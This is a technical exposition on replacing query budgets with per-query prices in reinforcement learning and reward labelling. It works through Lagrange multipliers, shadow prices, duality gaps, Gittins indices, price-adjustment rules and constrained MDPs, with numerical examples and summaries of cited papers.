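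They first derive a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is the sum of two terms. One depends only on the recorded data, so no number of labels can reduce it. The other depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the steps that the best policy would take. Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, their method, called SURE, estimates which steps are relevant as it goes along:

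1. It labels a small random sample of steps, 64 in most of the experiments.
2. It trains a cautious reward model, which predicts lower rewards where it is uncertain, and uses the predictions to train a policy.
3. It gives every unlabelled step a score by multiplying two numbers. One measures how likely the step is to lead towards states that currently look valuable, and the other measures how much a label would reduce the uncertainty about that step.
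4. It labels the 64 steps with the highest scores and returns to the second stage, until it has used all B labels.

Zhang and colleagues prove how quickly uncertainty falls under a closely related rule, which calculates exactly how much each label would reduce the model's uncertainty over a fixed set of relevant steps. If Φ is the average squared uncertainty over those steps, each label reduces it by at least Φ²/(2r), where r is the number of independent features needed to describe them, so Φ is at most 2r/B after B labels. The second term in the limit on the policy's shortfall contains the square root of Φ, so it shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, four times as many labels halve the term, as in Confidence-Budget Matching.

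The proof doesn't cover SURE itself, which approximates the exact calculation with less computation. The evidence for the approximation comes from experiments. In small artificial problems where the theory's assumptions held, SURE and the exact rule needed the same number of labels. With 48 states, both needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the performance of a policy trained on every label, while random selection needed 132.

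The advantage held in larger simulations. In Maze2d-Large, a navigation task, SURE reached the 95% mark after labelling 0.15% of the recorded states, compared with 2.88% for random selection. In HalfCheetah, where the agent controls a running robot, the figures were 0.71% and 7.06%. Selecting by uncertainty alone took 2.79% in the maze and 2.49% in HalfCheetah, which suggests that a good rule also has to consider where a step leads.

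The same experiments show how hard it is to set a budget in advance. The percentages for SURE correspond to roughly 480 labels in the small TwoRooms task, 1,400 in HalfCheetah, 4,000 in a medium-sized maze and 6,000 in the large one. A single budget of 2,000 labels for every task would have been about four times what TwoRooms needed, but only about half of what the medium maze needed and a third of what the large one needed. Zhang and colleagues could find the right numbers only afterwards, by comparing each policy with one trained on all the labels, which isn't possible when labels are actually scarce.

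### Budgets in preference-based training

In preference-based training, a person chooses the better of two short recordings of an agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns from these choices. The labels are comparisons instead of rewards, but they are scarce for the same reason. Recent studies usually fix the number of comparisons before training starts.

The fixed number is often part of the algorithm itself. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the budget B is an input, and the main loop runs exactly B times, requesting one comparison each time. The main loop in Driss, Davey and Akrour's *PB²* (2025) continues until the feedback budget is used up. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for training robot arms, takes as inputs the interval between feedback sessions and the number of comparisons in each session.

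*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise sets both the total number of comparisons and the interval between requests beforehand. While comparisons remain, the agent plans its actions to explore behaviour it is uncertain about. Once it has used them all, it stops this exploration and follows the policy it has learned. The main experiments use budgets common in earlier papers, which makes methods easier to compare but doesn't show how many comparisons to allot to a new task.

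With a fixed budget, the last queries may add much less than earlier ones. In PointMaze, a simulated navigation task, Driss and colleagues' method scored an average of 18.9 with 8 comparisons, 85.0 with 12, 132.2 with 16 and 146.1 with 20. Each extra comparison thus added about 17 points between 8 and 12, about 12 points between 12 and 16, and about 3 points between 16 and 20. These are averages of five runs that varied widely, so the exact gains are uncertain. If the pattern is real, whether the last four comparisons were worthwhile depends on the value of the evaluator's time, which the algorithm cannot take into account. In the experiments with both *PB²* and *UBP2*, a program that knew the true rewards made the comparisons, so they took up no evaluator's time.

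*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) is an exception. In one of its bandit algorithms, each comparison subtracts a cost c from the agent's reward, and the agent considers asking for one only when the two best-looking actions have similar expected rewards.

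## When a price and a budget give the same behaviour

In the two-episode example, an average budget of one query led to the same choices as a query cost of 1/2. Under fairly general conditions, every average budget has a matching query cost at which the best agent under the budget is also an optimal agent. The matching cost is the budget's Lagrange multiplier, λ, which replaces the constraint with a cost per query.

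### From the constraint to the price

As before, let R be the total task reward in a run and N the number of queries. With an average budget, the agent's problem is to maximise E[R] subject to E[N] ≤ B. Three steps turn it into the per-query problem:

1. Choose a number λ ≥ 0 and attach it to the constraint. The agent may now exceed the budget, but it loses λ for each query above B and gains λ for each query below it. The objective becomes E[R] − λ(E[N] − B).
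2. Multiply out the bracket, which gives E[R] − λE[N] + λB.
3. Drop the last term. Since λB is the same for every policy, it can't affect which policy is best.

What remains is E[R] − λE[N], the expected score in the per-query model with c = λ.

These steps don't yet show that the two problems have the same solution. If λ is too low, the agent will exceed the budget, and if it is too high, the agent will leave useful queries unused. The right λ is one at which an optimal agent makes exactly B queries on average. Suppose a policy does this and earns R*. Compare it with any other policy that keeps to the budget, earning R′ with N′ queries. The first policy has the best score at price λ, so

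E[R*] − λB ≥ E[R′] − λE[N′].

Moving λB to the other side gives E[R*] ≥ E[R′] + λ(B − E[N′]). The last term can't be negative, because the other policy makes at most B queries on average. So no policy within the budget earns more on average than the first policy.

The same argument shows that every price corresponds to some budget on the average number of queries. A policy that is optimal at a price c is also optimal among all policies that make no more queries on average. But whether a given budget has a matching price depends on how the best achievable reward grows with the budget.

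### The shadow price

Let W(B) be the largest increase in expected reward that an agent can achieve with an average budget of B labels, compared with having no labels. Suppose the agent faces five separate tasks, each with one label available, and the labels are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With a budget of two, the agent requests the labels worth 5 and 4, so W(2) = 9.

| Budget B | W(B) | Gain from the last query | Prices that give the same choices |
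|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 5 or more |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

At a price of 3.5, the agent gains 1.5 from the best label and 0.5 from the next, but would lose 0.5 on the third. It stops after two queries, as it would with a budget of two. Any price between 3 and 4 has the same effect. At exactly 3, the agent is indifferent to the third label, so it might make two queries or three.

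The shadow price is the slope of W, the extra task reward that one more unit of budget would bring. With a budget of two, a third query would add 3 units of reward, while losing a query would reduce reward by 4. W has a corner at that point, so any slope between 3 and 4 is a valid shadow price. The agent should accept a third label for less than 3 units of reward, and give up one of its two queries only for at least 4.

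In the two-episode example, W has no corners, so each budget has a single price. At a price of c, the agent queries in each episode with probability 1 − c, so it makes 2(1 − c) queries on average. Setting this equal to B gives c = 1 − B/2. The expected reward from those queries is W(B) = B − B²/4, and its slope is 1 − B/2, the same as the price. At B = 1, W is 3/4 and the slope is 1/2. Raising the average budget from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.0475, slightly less than 0.1 × 1/2, because the slope falls as B grows.

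A budget can also be larger than the agent can use. In the five-task example, a sixth query would add nothing, so its shadow price is zero. In general, either the agent uses its whole average budget or the matching price is zero.

### Why every average budget has a price

An agent that pays λ per query in effect chooses the budget B that maximises W(B) − λB. If W curved upwards over some range of budgets, the agent would never choose a budget inside that range, whatever the price. Each budget has a matching price only if W is concave, meaning that the gains from extra budget never increase.

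Let W(b) be the highest average return an agent can earn with an average of b queries per run. Suppose one policy earns 6 with an average of one query, and another earns 14 with an average of three. An agent that picks between them with equal probability before each run earns 10 with an average of two queries, so W(2) is at least 10. The same reasoning applies to any two points on the graph of W, so randomisation guarantees that the graph never falls below the straight line between them. An agent that can't randomise may face budgets that no price reproduces.

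Another way to check the match is to take the agent's best score at any price λ and add back λB. The total is never below W(B), because the best policy within the budget already gives a total of at least W(B). In the five-task example with a budget of two, a price of 2.5 gives a best score of 4.5 and a total of 4.5 + 2 × 2.5 = 9.5. A price of 4.5 gives 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, and a price of 3.5 gives 2 + 7 = 9, which equals W(2). The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such total and W(B). If it is zero, a search over prices finds the true value of the budget problem.

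*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a broad class of reinforcement learning problems, provided the agent may randomise. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare (Slater's condition). Any query budget B above zero meets Slater's condition, because the agent could choose never to query.

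The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. Total reward and total queries are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Given any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are a mixture of theirs, so its total reward and total queries are mixed in the same proportions. A policy made by averaging the two policies' action probabilities doesn't generally earn the average of their rewards. For the proof to cover an agent that learns from labels, the state has to include what the agent has learned so far.

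The theorem covers all possible policies, but a real program is usually limited to those its neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that this limit adds only a small error if the network is flexible enough. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ at each step. If each step has a reward of at most 1 and allows one query, the error is at most (1 + λ) × ε/(1 − γ), where λ is the price for a slightly tighter budget. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, this bound is 0.15, while the total reward could be as high as 100. The networks people use are often less flexible, because many output only the average of a distribution over actions and sometimes its spread.

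A designer therefore finds the same trade-offs between reward and queries by trying every price as by trying every budget. But usually no simple formula links a price to the matching budget. Paternain and colleagues note that stating a limit is often much easier than choosing a weight.

### Pandora's boxes

The best policy for one well-known problem can be described exactly, for both prices and budgets. The economist Martin Weitzman solved the version with prices in 1979. An agent faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward. It knows the probabilities of the possible rewards in each box, and the rewards in different boxes are independent. The agent pays to open a box and see the reward inside. It must open at least one box, may stop any time afterwards, and keeps the best reward it has found. Opening a box is like asking an expert to assess one option completely before a final choice,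 except that the agent earns nothing until that choice.

The solution gives each box a number called its Gittins index. Suppose the agent already has a reward of g and is considering a closed box with cost c and unknown reward f. The box helps only if f is greater than g, so the expected improvement is E[max(f − g, 0)]. The index is the value of g at which this improvement equals c. The agent should open the box if g is below the index, but not if g is above it.

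The optimal policy opens the unopened box with the highest index. It stops once the best reward found so far is at least as high as every remaining index.

Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, extend this solution to average budgets. Suppose the agent wants to maximize its expected final reward while keeping its expected total cost to at most B, where B is more than the cost of the cheapest box. They prove that, for some price λ ≥ 0 and some tie-breaking rule, the index policy is optimal if the agent computes the indices as if each box cost λc instead of c.

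For example, suppose there are two boxes and opening either takes one query. The steady box always contains 6, so its index is 6 − λ. The risky box contains 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Its index g solves 0.1 × (20 − g) = λ, so g = 20 − 10λ when λ ≤ 2.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the steady box | 5 | 4 |
| Index of the risky box | 10 | 0 |
| Best policy | Open the risky box, then the steady one if the risky box is empty | Open the steady box and stop |
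| Average number of queries | 1.9 | 1 |
| Expected final reward | 7.4 | 6 |

The price changes the order in which the agent opens the boxes as well as when it stops. The order switches at λ = 14/9 (about 1.56), where the two indices are equal. This is also the shadow price between the two policies, because 0.9 extra queries bring 1.4 extra reward, and 1.4/0.9 = 14/9. For an average budget of 1.5 queries, the agent uses this price and breaks the tie by opening the risky box first with probability 5/9, which gives an expected reward of about 6.78. With an average budget of 1.9 or more, the agent can get the best available reward every time, so the matching price is zero.

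A popular alternative is to divide each option's expected improvement by its cost and choose the highest ratio. In this example, that rule always opens the steady box first, because the expected improvement is 6 for the steady box and only 2 for the risky one. To reach an expected reward of 7.4, it would have to open both boxes every time, using 2 queries instead of 1.9. Xie and colleagues point out that when all tests cost the same, the rule picks the same ones whether that cost is 0.0001 or 1,000,000, so its choices can't become more cautious as the price rises.

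The proof uses the total from the previous section, which is the best score at price λ plus λB. As λ increases from zero, this total may fall at first, but it must eventually rise because the agent could always open one box that costs less than B, so the total has a minimum. If the minimum is at a positive price, at least one optimal policy at that price spends at most B and at least one spends at least B, and a random choice between them can spend exactly B on average. If the minimum is at zero, the agent can get the best reward in the boxes without exceeding its budget.

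The proof holds only if the boxes are independent, but in most practical searches one result helps to predict others. In that case, Xie and colleagues recalculate the indices after every test, but this method is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

### Adjusting the price during training

Without an exact solution, a designer has to search for the price. The search is easier because a higher price never makes an optimal agent query more on average. Suppose the agent earns R with N queries at price λ, and R′ with N′ queries at a higher price λ′. Each policy is the best at its own price, so

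E[R] − λE[N] ≥ E[R′] − λE[N′] and E[R′] − λ′E[N′] ≥ E[R] − λ′E[N].

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(E[N] − E[N′]) ≥ 0, so E[N′] can't be larger than E[N]. The designer should therefore raise the price if the agent overspends and lower it if the agent underspends.

A common method makes each change to the price λ proportional to the gap between the agent's average number of queries, E[N], and the budget, B. After measuring E[N], it replaces λ with λ + η(E[N] − B), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size, η, controls how much the price changes for a given gap.

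In the five-task example with a budget of two, suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.7. The agent makes five queries, three too many, so the price rises to 2.1. At 2.1 and again at 2.8, the agent makes three queries, one too many, so the price rises by 0.7 each time. At 3.5 the agent makes two queries and the price stops changing. With η = 2.2, the price eventually alternates forever between 2.2 and 4.4, skipping the prices in between at which the agent would make two queries.

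Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2019), in *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem*, apply this method to a program that buys information before making a decision, much as a doctor orders tests before a diagnosis. With their earlier approach, the user had to guess λ, train the program and see how much it spent. The new version takes the average budget as an input and alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting that price, so it doesn't have to finish training at each one.

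In one experiment, the program could buy up to 50 pieces of information per case at a cost of 1 each, and its target was to spend 10 per case on average. The price oscillated at first and then settled, and average spending approached the target by the end of training. Janisch and colleagues warn that the oscillations may continue, because their learning method produces policies that don't randomise. In that case, they suggest keeping the most accurate version that meets the budget.

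Janisch and colleagues also compared a price fixed at zero with a budget of 50, which was enough to buy everything, so the two settings should be equivalent. The budget version reached an average accuracy of about 94.3%, while the zero-price version peaked at about 94.0% and then got worse as it overfitted its training data. They suspect that the budget version's changing price prevented overfitting. The difference is small and comes from five runs of each version, but equivalent objectives can still lead to different results in training.

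To test hard budgets, Janisch and colleagues removed the price and blocked any purchase that would exceed the limit. On the same data, the hard budget did worse than an average budget of the same size, as expected when some cases are harder than others. On a set of diabetes records, however, the hard budget did better over part of the range. They attribute this to overfitting too, since it can't happen with optimal policies.

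Paternain and colleagues prove a limit on the number of price changes such a search needs if the program almost fully retrains its policy after each one. The search needs at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε) changes, where λ₀ is the starting price, λ* is the matching price, η is the step size and ε sets the accuracy. With λ₀ = 0, λ* = 3.5, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 613 changes. A larger step size reduces this number but leaves a larger final error. Retraining hundreds of times usually takes too much computation, so many programs update the policy and the price together and change the price more slowly.

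### Calculating a price in advance

A designer who can't do trial runs can calculate a safe price from the earlier limit on expected spending. Xie and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper on stopping rules, where C is again the cost of the compulsory first test and U is the expected gap between its result and the best possible one.

If the program multiplies every cost by λ, the limit becomes λ × E[total cost] ≤ U + λC. Dividing by λ gives E[total cost] ≤ U/λ + C. Setting the right side equal to the budget B and solving for λ gives

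λ = U/(B − C).

At this price, the program's expected spending is at most B, provided B is greater than C. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues set U to 50 percentage points of accuracy and allowed 10,000 seconds of computing after the initial tests. The formula then gives a price of 50/10,000 = 0.005 percentage points per second. U doesn't have to be exact, because an overestimate only raises the price and reduces spending.

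But the corresponding price per query, which is the expected value of perfect information divided by the budget, can be much too high. In the five-task example, complete information is worth 15, so a budget of two gives a price of 7.5. No label is worth that much, so the agent makes no queries and leaves its budget unused.

In their 2024 paper, Xie and colleagues therefore suggest using the formula only to set a starting price, then lowering the price as the program runs. Whenever no remaining test is worth its cost at the current price, the program divides the price by a fixed number, such as 2, and continues. In the five-task example, the price falls from 7.5 to 3.75, and the agent requests the two most valuable labels, which use up its budget.

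This works well in the example because all five labels remain available while the price falls. If the tasks came one at a time, the agent might reject the label worth 5 at the initial price and be unable to request it later. A decaying price therefore suits a search among fixed options better than a series of episodes.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues compared a decaying price that started at 0.1 with a fixed price of 0.0001. Their experiments used hard budgets, so the price only guided the choice of tests and the budget ended the run. The fixed price did better on one standard test problem with many local peaks, but it did poorly on a simulated robot-pushing task, where the decaying price came second among all the methods. In a separate comparison of fixed prices, high prices produced good results sooner, while low prices eventually produced better ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that a fixed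 price can do better if it is close to the right one, but that a decaying price is less sensitive to a bad initial choice.

### A separate price for each budget

A price that works for one budget will usually be wrong for another, which is a problem for an agent that has to work with many budgets. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) study this problem for language-model agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Their budgets limit the agent's own resources, such as turns or generated text, rather than an expert's time. At every turn, the agent reads its total budget and how much of it remains.

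Each agent trains with six different budgets. If a single constraint covered all six, the agent could exceed the small budgets and compensate by staying under the large ones. Lamb and colleagues therefore set a separate constraint, with its own multiplier, for each budget b. The agent may exceed b in at most a fraction δ of its attempts.

These multipliers are prices per overrun, not per unit of the resource. An attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus the learned price for budget b if it exceeds b. After each batch of attempts, the price rises if more than a fraction δ went over budget and falls if fewer did. The price can't exceed 1, so a success that goes over budget never scores less than a failure that stays within it.

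This method, called Rate, teaches the agent nothing when every attempt at a task fails and goes over budget. During training, the program compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget and reinforces the ones that score above average. If all eight fail and go over budget, they get the same score, however high the price is, so none is reinforced. A second method, Dual, adds a penalty for the size of the overrun, so the agent can learn to prefer smaller overruns. The penalty is 0.05 for a 10% overrun and 0.30 for a 60% overrun, with a maximum of 0.5. Dual also limits the learned price to 0.5, so the two penalties together can't exceed 1.

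Lamb and colleagues tested these methods and several simpler ones in eight experiments, using models of two sizes on tasks in simulated phone and computer apps and in a text-based grid world. They measured how often each agent succeeded within its budget. The table shows how far, on average, each method fell below the best method for each budget.

| Method | Treatment of spending during training | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
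|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned price per overrun, plus a penalty for its size | 2.92 |
| Gate | No reward for an attempt that goes over budget | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Fixed price per unit of the resource, from the first unit | 3.75 |
| Gate-Neg | Score of −1 for an attempt that goes over budget | 6.00 |
| Rate | Learned price per overrun only | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Attempt ends when the budget runs out | 7.56 |

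Linear-Cost is the closest of these to a query cost. It subtracts 1/(2b) for each unit of the resource used, up to a total of 1, so an agent that uses exactly its budget b loses half the value of a success. This simple rule did much better than Rate, whose price adapts to the agent's behaviour. Dual had the smallest shortfall, but it beat Gate by only 0.41 percentage points, and most comparisons used one training run per method. The results therefore don't show that learning a price for each budget is better than withholding the reward for overruns.

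Gate also did much better than Trunc, although neither rewards a success after the budget runs out. Gate lets the agent finish the attempt, so the program can compare its later actions with those of attempts that stayed within budget, whereas Trunc ends the attempt before those actions happen.

In the app tasks, the benefits of training extended to budgets the agents had not seen before. No learned price exists for those budgets, but the agent doesn't need one after training because it reads the budget directly. It can still overspend. A price that reaches its maximum during training can't rise further, even if the agent goes over budget too often. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict limit still needs an external cutoff.

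## When no single price can replace a budget

A single price can replace a budget only if several conditions hold. The agent must be able to randomise, and if several policies tie at the matching price, it must pick the right one. The budget must limit only the average number of queries, and someone must know the matching price. For real agents, at least one of these conditions often fails.

### Labels that are worth something only together

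Suppose an agent can request up to two labels. One label never changes its decision, but two together are worth 6. Without randomisation, W(B) is 0, 0 and 6 for budgets of 0, 1 and 2. At a price of λ per label, the pair has a net value of 6 − 2λ, so the agent requests both labels if λ is below 3 and neither if λ is above 3, and no price makes it request exactly one.

Under an average budget of one query, the agent can flip a coin before each run and request both labels if it lands heads, a strategy worth 3 on average. Under a hard budget of one, the agent can never request both labels, so the budget is worth 0.

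Suppose we add a label worth 2 by itself, for a separate task. With a hard budget of one query, the agent can request that label and gain 2. But no price per query leads to this policy. Below 3, the agent requests the pair and exceeds its budget. Above 3, it requests nothing, because the single label costs more than it is worth. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) calls multipliers "fail-safe" in a limited sense. Any solution they produce is a true solution, but they don't produce one for every problem.

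Noisy labels often cause such gaps. In an earlier example, a known action had a reward of 0.7, and an unknown action gave a reward of 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose the agent first requests a fixed number of labels, then chooses one action for the next 1,000 steps.

| Labels | Value over 1,000 steps | Gain from the last label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
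| 3 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 34.2 | 10.6 |

The agent switches to the unknown action only if favourable labels outnumber unfavourable ones by at least two. With three labels, all three must be favourable, so the third label adds little. If the agent can request at most four labels, it requests two at prices between about 6.1 and 11 and four at lower prices, and it never requests one or three.

*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes a similar pattern in laboratory work. When results are noisy, the value of repeating an experiment can follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first and then faster before it levels off. Experiments whose only outcomes are success and failure are especially prone to this. The paper suggests finding, for each option, the number of repetitions with the highest average value per repetition. The scientist then runs one experiment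 on the option with the highest average and recalculates. In the table, the average value per label peaks at 11 with two labels, so the agent would treat the first label as worth 11 instead of 0.

S-curves also affect how an agent should divide its labels between options. If the agent has two labels and two unknown actions like this one, requesting one label for each action is worth nothing, while requesting both for the same action is worth 22. The agent may therefore do best to ignore some options completely. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, show that the problem fades once each option has enough measurements, because further ones then have diminishing value.

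Whether labels have diminishing value also depends on the decision. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) studies a person who estimates a quantity and whose loss is the squared error. Suppose the quantity is a success rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The first success-or-failure result reduces the expected squared error by 1/36, the second by 1/72 and the third by 1/120. Every result improves the estimate a little, whereas a choice between two actions changes only when the evidence crosses a threshold. A price therefore works well for estimation. The person keeps buying results until the next one is worth less than it costs.

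*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) finds that information has diminishing value under a natural measure of its quantity, provided each amount comes in the form most useful for the decision. Information in the least useful form almost never has diminishing value. An agent that requests reward labels has little control over their form, because each answer is the reward of one action.

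### When the matching price leaves a tie

Randomising makes every average budget achievable, but the price doesn't determine how to randomise. In the example with two labels worth 6 together, the matching price is 3 for every average budget between 0 and 2. At that price, requesting both labels scores 6 − 6 = 0, the same as requesting neither, so an agent that only maximises its score has no reason to prefer any particular probability of requesting both. But an average budget of 1 requires requesting both half the time, and an average budget of 0.5 requires requesting both a quarter of the time.

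Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough to solve a constrained problem. Once that multiplier is fixed as the price, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. A standard algorithm may return such a policy even if the budget problem requires randomisation.

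His example has a main reward to maximise and a second reward whose average must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right otherwise, and only the first step counts. Starting on the right earns 1 of each reward. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from the second.

| Behaviour on the left | Average main reward | Average second reward |
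|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always move | 1 | −0.5 |
| Move one time in three | 0.5 | 0 |

The last policy is the best one that satisfies the limit. At a multiplier of 1, moving has a net value of 1 − 1 = 0, so all three policies have the same combined score. Szepesvári concludes that goals with such limits are an exception to the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a single reward can express any goal.

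In a problem with finitely many states and n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so an agent whose only limit is a query budget needs to randomise in at most one state. Designers may want to avoid randomness because it makes decisions harder to explain and reproduce, but without it, checking whether any policy satisfies the limits becomes NP-hard.

To meet an average budget of B queries, a designer can randomize between two policies that are optimal at the matching price, one using q₁ queries on average and the other q₂, with B between q₁ and q₂. The agent follows the second policy with probability (B − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁). In the two-label example, a budget of 0.5 gives a probability of (0.5 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 1/4.

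*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) builds this calculation into a learning algorithm. The agent's state includes its current allowance, and with each action it chooses an allowance for the rest of the run. If no single choice fits the current allowance, the agent chooses randomly between the nearest option below it and the nearest above. A designer can therefore change the budget after training. The method converged in simulated dialogue and driving tasks, but the theory doesn't guarantee convergence.

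### Adjusting the price while the agent is in use

With several limits, every policy can score the same under the matching prices. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that monitors two regions. From a central area it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. It can achieve this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step.

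With multipliers, each step in the centre scores 1, each step in the first region scores λ₁, and each step in the second scores λ₂. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, all policies have the same score. There is no duality gap, so the multipliers give the correct value of the best policy, but they don't identify the policy.

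Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a two-stage solution. During training, the agent receives the multipliers as part of its state and learns to act at many values of them. During use, a program keeps updating the multipliers with the rule from the previous section. As long as the price of a query stays above zero, it is a running total of past overspending multiplied by the step size η.

In the two-label example with an average budget of one query per run, suppose η is 0.5 and the price starts at 2.8. The agent requests both labels, one more than the budget, so the price rises to 3.3. In the next run it requests neither, and the price returns to 2.8. The agent therefore averages one query per run without randomizing. With an average budget of 0.5, the price rises from 2.8 to 3.55, then falls to 3.3, 3.05 and back to 2.8, so the agent requests both labels in one run out of four.

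This alternation is harmless because the price keeps changing during use. A similar alternation was a problem in the previous section because a designer who stopped training would have kept a single policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly standard conditions, the agent satisfies its limits in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is within ηD²/2 of the best possible, where D is the largest amount by which use in one step can differ from the limit.

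A smaller η improves this guarantee but makes the agent slower to correct its spending. Each query above the budget raises the price by η, so the total overspend can't exceed the rise in price divided by η. In the two-label example with a budget of one, a price that starts at 0 never exceeds 3 + η. The agent can therefore overspend by at most 7 queries if η is 0.5 and at most 301 if η is 0.01.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tried the two-region problem with a common alternative method, which keeps retraining the agent as the multipliers change. One multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the agent didn't change its behaviour until about round 390,000, because it had to relearn what to do.

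As another remedy, Szepesvári suggests changing the policy slowly and the price quickly during training. When he simulated this on a problem with one state and two actions, the policy settled on the right mixture. When the price changed more slowly than the policy, as in most of the published methods he discusses, the policy kept switching between the two actions. He had not seen a complete proof that his version works, and it converged slowly even on this simple problem.

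### Single runs that exceed the limit

Even with the right price, a single run can exceed the budget. In a version of the two-episode example with 100 episodes and an average budget of 50 queries, the matching price is still 1/2, and the number of queries varies like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. It exceeds 50 in about 46% of runs and 60 in about 2%. With 10,000 episodes and a budget of 5,000, the typical deviation is 50 queries, or 1% of the budget.

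The relative deviation shrinks because the episodes are independent. If all the episodes in a run are similar, a longer run doesn't reduce it. For example, a price might lead to no queries in half of all runs and 100 in the other half, for an average of 50. An expert who has agreed to answer 50 queries would then get twice that many in half the runs.

The simplest way to enforce a hard budget is to keep the price and stop the agent from querying once it has used up its budget. With 100 episodes, the agent then misses about two labels per run, each worth 3/4 on average, so the total value of its labels falls by 4%, from 37.5 to about 36.0. With 10,000 episodes, the total falls by about 15 out of 3,750, or 0.4%.

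Tracking the remaining budget reduces the loss further. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) studies an employer who interviews n candidates one at a time and can hire k of them. The employer sees each candidate's value before deciding and can't change a decision later. Each hiring rule is compared with an employer who sees all the candidates in advance. For a broad middle range of budgets, any rule that ignores how many places remain falls short of this benchmark by an amount that grows with √n. Such rules fill places at an uneven rate and tend to run out of them too soon.

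Their own rule compares the remaining budget with the remaining time. Suppose labels are worth 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The agent requests a label worth 2 only if it has enough queries left for at least half of the remaining episodes, and a label worth 1 only if it has enough for at least five-sixths of them. If labels can take only a fixed set of values, the expected loss stays below a constant however many episodes there are, though the constant can be large if one of the values is rare.

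Bray (2019), in *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations*, shows that the loss grows like log n when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the episode examples. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 doubles log n but multiplies √n by ten. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (2026) reports that fixed prices generally lose on the order of √n in a wider class of allocation problems too.

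### When the agent doesn't know the right price

The matching price of 1/2 depends on label values being spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 2, a price of 1/2 leads the agent to request 75% of labels instead of 50%, and a hard budget of 50 queries runs out after about 67 of the 100 episodes. If the values range only from 0 to 0.5, the agent requests no labels.

A Bayesian agent can set a price using its prior, but that price meets the budget only on average across the possible environments. Suppose the values are equally likely to range up to 1 or up to 2. A price of 2/3 then gives an average of 50 queries, with about 33 in the first environment and 67 in the second. This is optimal under an average budget, but it doesn't help an expert in the second environment who has agreed to only 50.

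The agent can instead adjust the price as it learns. After 20 episodes at a price of 1/2, an agent in the second environment has used about 15 queries, compared with 10 at an even pace. It has 35 left for the remaining 80 episodes. If it has learned that values range up to 2, it can raise the price to 1.125, which should make those queries last.

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies this kind of learning in a general model. Each arm gives a random reward and uses random amounts of several resources. The agent doesn't know the average rewards or resource use at first, and the run ends when any resource runs out. Because testing an arm also uses resources, a poor test leaves less for later rounds.

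The best policy may need several arms. Suppose two doctors can each carry out 50 treatments, each worth 1. One arm uses only the first doctor's time, and the other uses only the second's. An agent that always picks the same arm earns 50, while one that alternates earns 100.

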